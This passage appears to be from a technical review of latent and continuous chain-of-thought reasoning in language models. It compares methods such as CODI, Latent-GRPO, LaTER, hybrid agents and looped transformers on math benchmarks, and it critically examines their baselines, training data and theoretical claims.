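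Ouali and colleagues found a similar effect in FLaRe, which compresses a chain into a fixed set of vectors and trains a model to generate them from random noise. When the number of vectors rose from 8 to 32, the share of chains a decoder could reproduce exactly rose from 96.8% to 99.4%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. They argue that the model must generate, from the question alone, every detail the vectors hold, so more precise vectors are harder to produce.

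Extra latent steps may also add nothing because they become similar to each other. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this on GPT-2 with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. CODI's six steps alternate between two patterns. Steps 2, 4 and 6 have an average similarity of 0.80, and steps 1, 3 and 5 average 0.69, but the similarity between the two groups is only 0.25. In SIM-CoT, the last three steps are the most alike, at 0.81, probably because 99% of the training problems have fewer than six written steps, which leaves the last latent steps without a target.

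Li and colleagues designed their own method, PMPS, to prevent this. It learns a set of reference vectors and describes both the latent steps and the written chain's hidden states by how closely they match each vector. Training then pushes each latent step toward the description of its corresponding part of the chain, and spreads the steps over different reference vectors. The two patterns disappear on GPT-2. On MATH, however, PMPS beats CODI by only 2.2 points with Llama 3B and 2.0 with Qwen3-4B, and it trails the written chain by 10 and 19 points, respectively. Similarity between latent steps therefore seems to be a small part of the problem, although Li and colleagues measured it only on GPT-2.

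### Slow training and repetitive data

CODI is also slow to train, because its latent steps run in sequence. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, one training step with 16 examples on Llama 1B took 822 ms for CODI and 343 ms for C-MTP. On Qwen 1.5B, the times were 1,126 ms and 306 ms. Given equal training time on part of GSM8K-Aug, C-MTP does better. It scored 33.6% after training on 175,000 examples, while CODI got through 88,000 in about the same time and scored 26.0%. With the full data, CODI scored 53.0% and C-MTP 40.7%. (C-MTP uses spans of four here.) Slow training can't explain the MATH results, since C-MTP trains quickly and does no better there.

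The repeated templates in GSM8K-Aug may explain more. To measure how much the templates help, Yerram and colleagues grouped problems by their number of written steps and split each group into two halves that shared no templates. They trained on one half and tested on each half separately, then did the same with the halves swapped. The table averages the two sets of results.

| Written steps | CODI, seen templates | CODI, new templates | C-MTP, seen templates | C-MTP, new templates |
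|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.8% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 41.1% | 26.8% | 55.9% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 24.4% |

New templates lower accuracy for both CODI and C-MTP. Yerram and colleagues conclude that indirect supervision overfits to the templates it has seen, but the results don't clearly support this. On four-step problems, CODI loses less accuracy than C-MTP, and it is also weak on the templates it trained on. The number of steps matters much more than the template. CODI's accuracy falls from 75.8% on two-step problems to 18.2% on four-step problems, even though the researchers raised its latent steps from four to eight. A written-chain model would probably decline too, but the experiment doesn't include one.

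Repetition explains why GSM8K scores look good but not why MATH scores are bad, since the MATH models trained on MATH. A more likely cause of the bad scores is too little training data. The standard MATH training set has 7,500 problems, and Yerram and colleagues kept only the model's correct solutions. Unless they sampled each problem many times, that left a few thousand examples at most, compared with about 385,000 in GSM8K-Aug.

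This shortage of training examples would hurt the latent methods far more than the written chain. The written-chain model trained on its own output and had almost nothing new to learn, while CODI and C-MTP had to learn a new way of reasoning from the same few examples. On GSM8K, CODI reached only 20.9% with 50,000 examples. Too little training could therefore partly explain the collapse on MATH, but the study has no run with more data to test this.

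### What theory predicts

Zou and colleagues, whose equation for growing noise appears above, argue that latent reasoning inherently has trouble with calculation. They say a model must commit to one option to calculate exactly but keep several open to search well, and it can't do both in a single step. They measure commitment by the probability of the most likely token, which they call the Symbolic Index. At 0.99, the top token's score leads the next by at least 4.6, so small disturbances can't change the choice, but at 0.6 the guaranteed lead is only 0.4.

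One argument that written chains search badly assumes that training on fixed solutions makes each written step almost certain. The more certain a step is, the further its probabilities are from an even spread over the valid options, but this follows directly from the assumption. The argument also concerns only a single chain, and a user can sample many.

They argue that Coconut's training compresses the past while preserving what helps predict the future, and that this caps the probability of any option at a latent step. They use the cap to derive a limit on how far the probabilities can be from an even spread. The derivation works for two options but not for three. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 are within a cap of 0.6, but giving a valid option zero probability makes the distance infinite.

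Zou and colleagues argue, as noted earlier, that in calculation, writing a token down removes small errors, while a latent step passes them on. Their claim about written chains is true by definition, because they exclude any noise that changes the token. For latent chains, their theorem states an exact formula for the error, but the proof establishes only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the error must grow.

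C-MTP does not fit this explanation well. It picks real tokens at every step, as a written chain does, yet it performs about as badly as CODI on MATH. Its visible errors are wrong tokens rather than small noise.

Zou and colleagues also claim that training in stages is theoretically necessary. In their proof, they assume that a model trained without stages learns from latent steps that are worse than ideal by a fixed amount, and conclude that the model stays worse. Coconut does fail without stages, but CODI trains without them and reaches 53% on Llama 1B, so the claim doesn't hold for latent reasoning in general.

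The experiments use GPT-2 with six latent steps. As random noise increased, the written chain's accuracy on GSM8K stayed flat up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's began to fall at the smallest amounts. This fits the theory, although the noise entered the two methods at different points. It could only affect the choice of token in the written chain, while in Coconut it went straight into the next input.

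Coconut tolerated noise better on ProsQA, which Zou and colleagues attribute to search needing less precision. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 barely uses its latent steps there. The theory is meant to explain Coconut's lead over the written chain on ProsQA, but for the same reason, that lead is weak evidence that latent steps search well.

The mathematical case for latent steps is better on graph search, which means deciding whether a chain of links leads from one node to another. Zhu and colleagues proved that their two-layer model can solve this task in D latent steps, where D is the length of the longest shortest path between connected nodes. For a fixed-depth model that writes out its chain, the best known method takes on the order of n² tokens for n nodes. On a 23-node ProsQA network, that would be about 500 tokens, compared with a handful of latent steps. The proof shows that suitable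 weights exist, but not that a pretrained model will learn them.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows more generally that latent steps are efficient on problems that split into parts a model can work on in parallel. Written chains, by contrast, can perform randomized approximate counting, which means estimating how many solutions a problem has by making random choices. A typical MATH solution has little in common with graph search, because each line tends to depend on the exact result of the one before. The advantage on graphs is therefore little evidence of what would happen on long mathematical chains.

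A compact method can still work when the written chain is long. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* describes a model that produces short thoughts while it reads the input and adds them to the embeddings of later tokens. On tasks that require tracking a changing state, it handled sequences longer than those it saw in training, and did so better than written chains. However, its thoughts begin as ordinary tokens, and it still does worse than the written chain on mathematics.

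### Other tests on MATH

*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Yerram and colleagues, that compact latent states can absorb long reasoning traces and keep much of their value. Three other papers from 2026 tested this on MATH or MATH500. The table gives results before any reinforcement learning, with mean lengths in brackets where the papers report them.

| Model | Latent method | No chain | Written chain | Latent | Accuracy retained |
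|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | CODI | not given | 16.2% | 7.7% | 48% |
| Llama 3B | PMPS | not given | 21.0% (120) | 11.0% (15) | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | PMPS | not given | 38.6% (132) | 19.6% (18) | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | DLR | 20.8% | 29.2% (325) | 29.4% (27) | 101% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | DLR | 29.4% | 55.8% (292) | 35.4% (28) | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | DLR | 33.5% | 69.4% (311) | 39.8% (27) | 57% |

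The first row comes from *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, in which Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained on OpenR1-Math-220k, a large set of long mathematical solutions. In the same test, Coconut got 5.2% and their own method, PLaT, got 2.5%. With 128 attempts per problem, PLaT found at least one correct answer for 44.8% of problems, compared with 38.7% for CODI and 77.7% for the written chain. This setup had far more long solutions than MATH alone provides, yet CODI still kept only about half of the written chain's accuracy, so a lack of data probably doesn't fully explain the results of Yerram and colleagues.

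The PMPS rows probably overstate how well the latent method compares with written chains, because the written-chain models are weak. Li and colleagues trained those models on the short solutions that come with MATH, and Qwen3-4B reached only 38.6%. Ramji and colleagues got 91.2% on MATH500 from a Qwen3-4B that wrote about 1,500 tokens per problem. PMPS would retain roughly a fifth of that accuracy.

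DLR, by Chang and colleagues, gives the most favorable results. It renders each written chain as an image, compresses the image with a text-reading model and replaces the result with entries from a list of 10,000 codes. The language model then learns to write these codes as new tokens. On the 2B model, DLR matches the written chain, which adds only 8.4 points over answering directly. On the 4B and 8B models, the written chain adds 26.4 and 35.9 points, while DLR adds about 6. CODI shows the same pattern on GSM8K, where larger models gain more from writing the chain but no more from latent steps.

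Reinforcement learning raises DLR's scores to 34.0%, 44.6% and 54.0% on the three models, with about 29 codes per problem. On the two larger models, DLR then keeps 57% to 58% of the gain from writing the chain, at a compression ratio of about 10. This is much better than any result in Yerram and colleagues' study, but the written-chain models had no reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues' comparison with CODI on GSM8K is less useful, because they take CODI's score of 7.3% on Qwen3-4B from earlier papers, and a model with no chain scores 27.4%.

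*SCALER* (2026) provides similar evidence from questions about images. It tested four earlier latent methods with up to 1,000 latent steps. Up to 30 steps helped on simple questions, but on harder ones three of the methods got worse at 100 steps or more and the fourth stopped improving. The paper's own method kept improving on the hardest questions up to 1,000 steps, so the decline isn't inevitable.

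Continuous vectors can support very long mathematical reasoning if they don't have to shorten it. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to think in mixtures of about 12,000 learned vectors, which start out as the embeddings of common tokens. After reinforcement learning, it scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH500, compared with 31.8% and 87.1% for the same model trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary text. Each continuous step takes slightly less compute than a text step, but the continuous version used 10,281 steps per AIME problem and the text version used 8,928.

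## Hybrid and reinforcement-trained methods on competition mathematics

Methods that replace the whole written chain of thought lose much of its accuracy on MATH, and Coconut scores only 16.3% on AIME 2025 even with a 14-billion-parameter model. Several groups report better results on similar problems with methods that keep latent steps close to the model's vocabulary, add reinforcement learning, or leave part of the reasoning in text. These methods save between about a fifth and three quarters of the steps, and much of this variation comes from differences in the text models they are compared against.

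### Mixing word embeddings

Soft Thinking, which Zhen Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no training. Instead of picking one token at each step, it keeps the K most likely ones and feeds back an average of their embeddings, weighted by probability:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_K e_K

If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.7 and "subtract" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding for "add" plus 0.3 times the embedding for "subtract". This is meant to let the model pursue both options until later steps rule one out.

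In practice, mixing tokens doesn't seem to let a model explore several solutions at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that off-the-shelf models process these mixtures almost exactly like single tokens, with cosine similarities above 0.99. They also doubt that mixing tokens is the right goal, since a blend of "(" and "{" reflects uncertainty about punctuation rather than two ways to solve the problem. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) cites Wu and colleagues' explanation that the most likely token dominates the mixture, so the model mostly predicts what would follow that token, and the next mixture continues down the same path. By this account, Soft Thinking works much like always picking the most likely token.

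Replacing tokens with mixtures doesn't save tokens, because each mixture takes the place of one token. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reasoning chains don't get shorter.

### Latent-SFT

In Latent-SFT, Deng and colleagues keep the mixtures of token embeddings but train the model to put several tokens' worth of reasoning into each one. A mixture stays within the range of inputs that a pretrained model can handle, whereas hidden states have quite different statistics from token embeddings.

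Training starts by turning written chains into mixtures. The researchers cut each chain into segments of, for example, two tokens and put a placeholder after each segment. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the model, reads the chain up to each placeholder, and the output matrix turns its hidden state there into probabilities α, which are the weights of the mixture. The model must then reconstruct the rest of the chain and the answer from the question and the mixtures so far, without seeing the earlier part of the chain. This penalizes mixtures that leave out something the solution needs.

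Next, the model learns to generate the mixtures itself:

loss = KL(α, q) at latent positions − log P(correct token) at text positions

Here q is the model's own set of probabilities, and KL measures how far q is from α. Adding random noise to the targets keeps the model from memorizing them.

Deng and colleagues tested Latent-SFT on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, Latent-SFT scored 79.8% with 759 steps, compared with 73.8% and 2,766 tokens for the written chain. On AIME 2024, it scored 19.2% with 1,484 steps, compared with 17.7% and 4,016 tokens. When its vectors were raw hidden states instead of mixtures, Latent-SFT's scores fell to 67.8% on MATH500 and 7.8% on AIME 2024.

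The written-chain scores are less convincing because Deng and colleagues limited every chain to about 4,000 tokens. Written chains averaged 4,016 tokens on AIME, so nearly every attempt must have reached the limit. A similar 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averages 18,546 tokens on AIME 2025 when it has enough tokens to finish. Latent-SFT may lead on AIME mainly because its chains fit within the limit.

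### Reinforcement learning on mixtures

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common way to train reasoning models. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely, which requires a probability for each step. Unlike a sampled text token, a raw hidden state has no such probability because the model computes it without any random choice. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) explains that mixtures avoid this problem. The software can add random noise to the log-probabilities before mixing, and the known distribution of the noise then gives the step a probability.

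An earlier method, Soft-GRPO, does this, but it lowered Latent-SFT's average score on hard problems from 27.0% to 24.4%. *Latent-GRPO* traces part of the failure to the sign of the noise. For each token in a mixture, the update to its log-probability is roughly proportional to

A × (1 − e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the noise added to that token. If Δ is 1, the update is 0.63A. If Δ is −1, it is −1.72A, so training makes the token less likely even though it was part of a correct attempt. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which is negative about 37% of the time.

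Latent-GRPO limits the noise to a fixed range and then shifts it to make it always positive. Adding the same constant to every token's score leaves the mixture unchanged, so the shift corrects the direction of the update without changing the model's input. Training collapsed when the researchers removed this fix.

The method also excludes attempts that reach the length limit, since these have probably drifted to mixtures from which the model can't finish. When several attempts at a question are correct, only the most likely one updates the first latent step, because a latent model that learns two good openings at once may produce an average of them that doesn't lead to a solution. A text model avoids this problem because it can learn both openings and sample one.

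The table gives results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with mean reasoning length in brackets.

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text fine-tuning | 67.4% (2,662) | 13.4% (6,423) | 6.8% (6,550) | 32.1% (3,555) | 29.9% (4,798) |
| Text GRPO | 75.2% (2,982) | 16.6% (7,500) | 19.8% (6,815) | 38.3% (4,568) | 37.5% (5,466) |
| Latent-SFT | 64.9% (1,070) | 6.7% (1,651) | 6.6% (1,299) | 29.7% (1,214) | 27.0% (1,309) |
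| Latent-GRPO | 80.4% (929) | 26.6% (2,548) | 23.2% (1,735) | 36.7% (1,384) | 41.7% (1,649) |

Latent-GRPO beats text GRPO by 4.3 points on average with 3.3 times fewer steps (1,649 steps versus 5,466 text tokens). Denser steps explain only part of that reduction. The training data has one latent step for every two text tokens. If reinforcement learning leaves that ratio unchanged, 1,649 steps would correspond to about 3,300 tokens, so denser steps would account for a factor of 2 and shorter solutions for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

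The text model also seems to have trouble finishing its solutions. Its training solutions were at most about 4,000 tokens long, yet after fine-tuning it averaged over 6,400 tokens on AIME. After GRPO with an 8,192-token limit, it averaged 7,500 on AIME 2024. Many of these attempts were probably repeating themselves or hitting a limit. Even with 64 attempts per problem, the text model solved only 23.3% of AIME 2024, while Latent-GRPO with sampling noise solved 50.0%. The training budgets also differed, with 10 epochs for text fine-tuning and 70 for the last stage of Latent-SFT alone.

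The accuracy lead is most reliable on MATH500, where 5.3 points is about 26 problems, compared with three problems on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025. The researchers left out existing reasoning models because they didn't have those models' full training data and couldn't prepare an equally good latent starting point. The result therefore applies to a model that began with little long-form reasoning ability.

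### Leaving exact numbers in text

Latent-GRPO compresses every part of a solution at about the same rate. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses only the parts that a small network can predict with confidence. The network drafts up to five upcoming tokens, and a gate scores each one. The method keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that scores below a threshold, and a compressor turns them into a single vector. If the first token scores too low, the model writes its next token normally. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, with a larger reward for those that use fewer text tokens.

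In a test of the compressor alone on GSM-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 54.7% with its full written chain. Compressing random spans of two to five tokens lowered the score to 17.3%, while compressing only spans without numbers lowered it to 51.8%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of spans determines accuracy. However, the random version kept about 30% of the original length and the number-preserving version kept about 80%, so some of the difference comes from compressing less.

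Xie and colleagues tested the full method only on grade-school mathematics. On Qwen3-4B with sentence traces, the written chain averaged 79.2% over four test sets with 70 tokens. The selective method averaged 73.5% with 34 tokens at one gate setting, about six fewer tokens than TokenSkip, a text method that teaches a model to leave out less informative words and also averaged 73.5%.

For competition problems, Xie and colleagues added a similar gate to Latent-GRPO, which lets the model choose how much text each step should cover. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score over the same four hard test sets rose from 41.7% to 43.4%, and the mean length fell from 1,649 to 1,546 steps, a 6% saving on top of Latent-GRPO's. Before reinforcement learning, the gate lowered the average score from 27.0% to 26.2%, which they attribute to dividing a small training set between the gate and the reasoning.

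### LaTER: latent steps first, then text

*LaTER* ("latent-then-explicit reasoning"; Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written chain and adds a short latent phase before it. The latent phase is meant to explore possible approaches, and the written chain to work one out and check it. The experiments use models that already reason at length, so the text baselines are much stronger than the ones above.

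#### The switching rule

The basic version needs no training. It converts each hidden state h into an input with a fixed matrix built from the model's own weights:

next input = W_a h, where W_a ≈ W_out⁺ W_in

W_in is the input embedding matrix, W_out is the output matrix, and W_out⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. At each latent step, the software also computes the probabilities for the next token. It uses them only to decide when to stop. The model switches to text as soon as one of two things happens:

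- The most likely token is one that would normally end the reasoning or the response.
- The entropy, −Σ p log p, rises above 7. This is as uncertain as a choice among about 1,100 equally likely tokens.

The keys and values from the latent phase stay in the cache, so the written chain can draw on them.

Li and colleagues arrived at this rule after trying a fixed number of latent steps. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-14B scored 70.0% with text alone and 63.3% with the best fixed settings, around 50 to 60 latent steps. More steps lowered accuracy further.

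The table compares text alone with the adaptive rule. The numbers in brackets are mean tokens, including latent steps.

| Model | Version | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Text | 33.3% (18,546) | 82.6% (2,932) | 39.9% (6,186) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | LaTER | 30.0% (11,622) | 79.8% (2,927) | 41.9% (5,896) |
| Qwen3-14B | Text | 70.0% (15,730) | 93.4% (3,472) | 62.6% (6,301) |
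| Qwen3-14B | LaTER | 73.3% (10,661) | 97.2% (2,887) | 60.6% (4,445) |
| OLMo3-32B-Think | Text | 60.0% (17,042) | 97.6% (4,197) | 61.6% (10,460) |
| OLMo3-32B-Think | LaTER | 60.0% (13,251) | 93.6% (3,427) | 60.1% (7,145) |

On AIME 2025, the method cuts tokens by 22% to 37%, and no model's accuracy changes by more than one problem out of 30. On MATH500, accuracy rises 3.8 points for Qwen3-14B but falls 4.0 points for OLMo3-32B, so the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

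It is unclear why the text gets so much shorter. The latent phase typically lasts only 40 to 50 steps, and Qwen3-14B saves about 5,000 tokens on AIME. If the latent steps did the reasoning that the missing text would have done, each would have to replace more than 100 tokens, which seems unlikely for a model that never trained on such inputs. The unusual start may instead make the model write more directly. A control with 45 blank or random vectors in the same place would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

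The text phase doesn't always correct a bad plan from the latent phase. One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill the top three rows of a Sudoku. With text alone, Qwen3-14B reached the correct count of 9! × 56 × 6⁶. With LaTER, it treated the third block as fixed by the first two, which lost a factor of 6³ and gave the wrong answer. Entropy never rose above 1.6 during the latent phase, so low uncertainty didn't guarantee a sound plan.

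#### The trained version

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B to use the latent phase. For each of 69,745 problems with long written solutions, a stronger model summarized the approach in a few sentences, then wrote a shorter solution from that summary, on average 61% as long as the original. In training, latent steps replace the summary, with about one step for every two tokens, or 41 steps on average. A small learned network replaces the fixed matrix, and an extra loss term teaches the model when to stop. The latent steps have no targets of their own and are trained only through errors in the text that follows.

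The new solutions are shorter, so any model trained on them would write less. Li and colleagues therefore trained a text-only version on the same data.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text only | 70.0% (15,730) | 93.4% (3,472) | 62.6% (6,301) |
| Trained, text only | 73.3% (12,687) | 94.0% (3,014) | 61.1% (5,885) |
| Trained LaTER | 80.0% (10,575) | 96.4% (2,541) | 63.1% (3,885) |

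On AIME, trained LaTER uses 33% fewer tokens than the original model but only 17% fewer than the text-only version with the same training. About 59% of the saving therefore comes from shorter training solutions. On GPQA, text-only training accounts for 17% of the saving. The 10-point accuracy gain on AIME is three problems, and the text-only version also gained one of them.

### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

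Zou and colleagues' agents can switch between text and latent steps many times in one solution. They write text to call tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine, and to record key decisions, but do much of the reasoning in between in latent steps.

#### The adapter and the switching tokens

A small adapter turns each hidden state into the next input:

next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a standard nonlinear function. The adapter only has to learn a correction to h, not a whole new vector. The 14B agent scores 88.2% on MATH500 with the adapter and 71.4% when it trains with unmodified hidden states.

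Two new tokens control switching into and out of latent mode. The model enters latent mode by generating the opening token like any other token. It leaves when the adapter's output is closer to the closing token's embedding than to any other token's. Each latent span must last between 16 and 256 steps.

#### Training

Zou and colleagues started with 54,000 written solutions that include tool calls. Other language models labeled each reasoning step as text or latent, using the entropy of the model to be trained as one guide. Steps that the model could predict confidently became latent, while tool calls and important decisions stayed in text. The labeling only inserts switching tokens, so removing them restores the original solution.

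The adapter then learns to match the embedding of the text token that each latent position replaced. Each latent step stands for one text token, so this stage involves no compression.

A further training stage prepares the model for the small errors that build up when it reads its own latent steps. Zou and colleagues run each training example twice, first recording the adapter's outputs and then using them as inputs in place of the correct embeddings. This stage raised the 14B model's score on AIME 2025 from 23.8% to 32.5%.

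The last training stage is reinforcement learning. The latent steps involve no sampling, so the update uses only the probabilities of text tokens and replays the recorded latent steps unchanged. The reward depends on correctness, format and tool use, but not on length. During this stage, the agent gradually shifts more of its reasoning into latent mode.

#### Where the saving comes from

The hybrid agents use 35.5% to 54.7% fewer steps than text agents of the same size, counting text and latent steps together. At 14B, the mean is under 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,200 for the text agent. Accuracy on competition problems is about the same as with text GRPO on the same data. The 14B hybrid agent scores 43.3% on AIME 2025 and the text agent 40.8%, a difference within the reported margin of error of about 3.8 points.

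The saving looks much smaller on mathematics alone. In a separate analysis by Zou and colleagues of MATH500 and two years of AIME, the 14B hybrid agent used 284 text tokens and 183 latent steps per problem, while the text agent used 497 text tokens. The hybrid agent's combined total is only 6% lower at 14B, and 21% lower at 8B. Most of these problems come from MATH500, so the saving on AIME could be different. The larger overall figure probably depends heavily on other tasks.

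To find out what the latent steps contribute, the researchers altered them while the agents worked on MATH500.

| Change to the latent steps | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Replace each with the nearest token's embedding | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Shuffle the order within each span | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| End each span after one step | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Replace each with the average latent vector | 53.6% | 58.4% |
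| Use latent steps from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Block latent mode | 80.4% | 78.8% |

The agents rely on their latent steps. Replacing those steps with ones from another problem lowers their scores by about 40 points, whereas a similar swap barely affected the Coconut models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The latent steps hold little information that words couldn't. Replacing each one with the embedding of its nearest token lowers the 14B agent's accuracy by one percentage point, or five problems out of 500, even though the agent is then in effect generating text like an ordinary model. This small drop fits the training, in which each latent step learned to imitate one token. When converted to words, the latent spans read like rough notes, such as "there's a specific in in physics or to the color of light".

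If each step carries about as much information as a token, the agent must be saving steps by using a shorter line of reasoning, which a text model might also be able to learn. Zou and colleagues don't report how many steps the agent took with nearest-token replacement, and they don't compare it with a text agent trained to be brief. Either the step count or the comparison would show whether the saving requires latent vectors.

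### Larger savings, weaker baselines

The largest percentage savings come from comparisons with the shortest or weakest text reasoning. The table shows results on AIME 2025, except for the hybrid agent's lengths, which are averages over several kinds of task.

| Method | Model | Text baseline | With latent steps | Cut in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.8% (6,815) | 23.2% (1,735) | 75% |
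| Hybrid agent | Qwen3-14B-Base | 40.8% (about 2,200) | 43.3% (under 1,000) | 55% |
| LaTER, untrained | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.3% (18,546) | 30.0% (11,622) | 37% |
| LaTER, untrained | Qwen3-14B | 70.0% (15,730) | 73.3% (10,661) | 32% |
| LaTER, untrained | OLMo3-32B-Think | 60.0% (17,042) | 60.0% (13,251) | 22% |
| LaTER, trained | Qwen3-14B, text-only training on the same data | 73.3% (12,687) | 80.0% (10,575) | 17% |

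The hybrid agent and LaTER are the most useful to compare because both use 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Zou and colleagues started with the base model, which was not trained in long reasoning, and allowed at most 4,096 steps per mathematics problem. Li and colleagues started with the finished reasoning model and allowed about 38,000 tokens. The finished model scores 70.0% by writing text alone, nearly 27 points more than the hybrid agent, even though the agent can also run Python.

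The finished model's average solution is almost four times as long as the hybrid agent's limit. Zou and colleagues therefore measured their 55% cut on a model that doesn't do the long reasoning that makes written chains take so much compute. Such a model's solutions may be easier to shorten, or it may write less efficiently in a way that training can improve. In absolute terms, the hybrid agent saves about 1,200 steps per question, while LaTER saves about 5,000 tokens on AIME from a much better starting point.

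LaTER's smaller percentages are thus better evidence about strong reasoning models. Even with these savings, the models write over 10,000 tokens per problem, which suggests that they still need most of their written reasoning. Latent steps make up less than 1% of what remains. To test whether the larger percentage carries over, Zou and colleagues would need to train the finished Qwen3-14B as a hybrid agent and allow it enough tokens for its usual solutions.

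## Recurrent depth and the evidence from frontier models

Hybrid methods shorten a written chain by replacing some of its words with vectors, whereas recurrent depth keeps the chain in words and adds computation before the model generates each one. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, has no latent steps to count, so any token saving must come from a shorter written chain. In September 2026, a news report linked this design to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models available. Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor to reach the same accuracy. Latent reasoning could explain this, but larger and better-trained models also write shorter chains, and the evidence on Astra doesn't separate the two causes.

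### More computation before each token

A looped transformer runs each position through the same stack of layers several times. If F is the stack and r is the number of passes, then

h⁽⁰⁾ = e(xₜ)

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = F(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾), for i = 1 to r

probabilities for the next token = softmax(W h⁽ʳ⁾)

Attention works as usual, so the position can draw on earlier positions in each pass. The passes share the same weights, but the vectors change, so the model normally stores separate keys and values for each pass.

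Coconut passes the hidden state to the next position in place of a word. A looped transformer returns the hidden state to the bottom of the stack at the same position, and the next position still starts from the embedding of a written token. LOTUS also loops, but it does so over blank positions that replace the written chain of thought.

An extra pass through its layers could let a model skip a line of working. In the Bella problem, a model might write 18\*12=216 because it can't do both the multiplication and the subtraction that follows in one pass. With a second pass, it might do both before writing anything, and its chain of thought would start at 144.

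A looped model trained on the same written solutions as an ordinary model will tend to write solutions of the same length. Its solutions get shorter only if training rewards short ones or if the model stops once it has the answer. Two passes per token roughly double the computation, so the solutions must be about half as long for the total to match an ordinary model's.

Looping probably helps more with calculation than with recall. In a September 2026 review of the research, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, described an experiment from the 2025 paper *Beyond Parameters*. With the number of weights fixed, reusing layers barely changed how much a model could memorize, but it improved accuracy on multi-step math problems. If looping shortens chains of thought, the written steps most likely to disappear are therefore those that combine facts the model already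 has.

### Whether looped models write shorter chains

Recurrent depth goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applies one layer repeatedly. At each step, a small learned function gives every position a probability of stopping, and the position stops once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold, so hard tokens can get more passes than easy ones. Later models differ mainly in which layers they repeat and how they choose the number of passes.

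Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, four shared layers that run in a loop, and two closing layers. Each loop receives the previous loop's output together with the output of the opening layers, which keeps the input available throughout. The number of loops varies at random during training, so a user can choose it afterward. The model can also stop looping early when two loops in a row give nearly the same probabilities for the next token.

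According to Raschka, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short text, levels off after about eight loops, while GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval benefit from more. This pattern would be expected if loops replace some of the reasoning a model would otherwise write out. But these results measure accuracy rather than token use, and the model can still write out a chain of thought when it loops.

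ByteDance's Ouro runs much deeper. The 2.6-billion-parameter version, Ouro-Thinking, sends each token through 48 layers four times. A learned exit gate selects which pass supplies the output, but the released software computes all four first.

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a downloadable model from July 2026, runs 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. They also found that a model trained with loops from the start did better than an ordinary pretrained model converted to loops.

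The Full-bandwidth Transformer (August 2026) uses a different kind of recurrence. It carries the final hidden state forward to the next position, as Coconut does, but keeps the written token as well:

input at position t+1 = gate(e(xₜ₊₁), hₜ)

The learned gate controls how the new token's embedding combines with the old hidden state, so the next position can use information that the chosen token left out. In the Bella problem, the model could write "216" and also pass a partly finished subtraction to the next position.

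| Model | Separate layers | Layers run for each token | Effect on chain length, as described by Raschka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, 3.5B | 8 | 36 with 8 loops, 132 with 32, 260 with 64 | not given |
| Ouro-Thinking, 2.6B | 48 | 192 | not given |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 44 | not given |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer, 1B | not given | each layer once | shorter on MATH500, but not after instruction tuning |

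Only the last of these includes a measurement of chain length. On MATH500, the 1-billion-parameter base model produced shorter chains with the feedback than without it, and its accuracy stayed the same or improved. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses, the feedback no longer shortened the chains.

One likely explanation is that the tuned model copied the length of the example responses, even if it no longer needed every line. Shorter training solutions also accounted for much of LaTER's saving on AIME. If this explanation is right, extra hidden computation can make part of a chain unnecessary, but the model may still write that part. Developers would then have to train the model to write shorter chains to save tokens.

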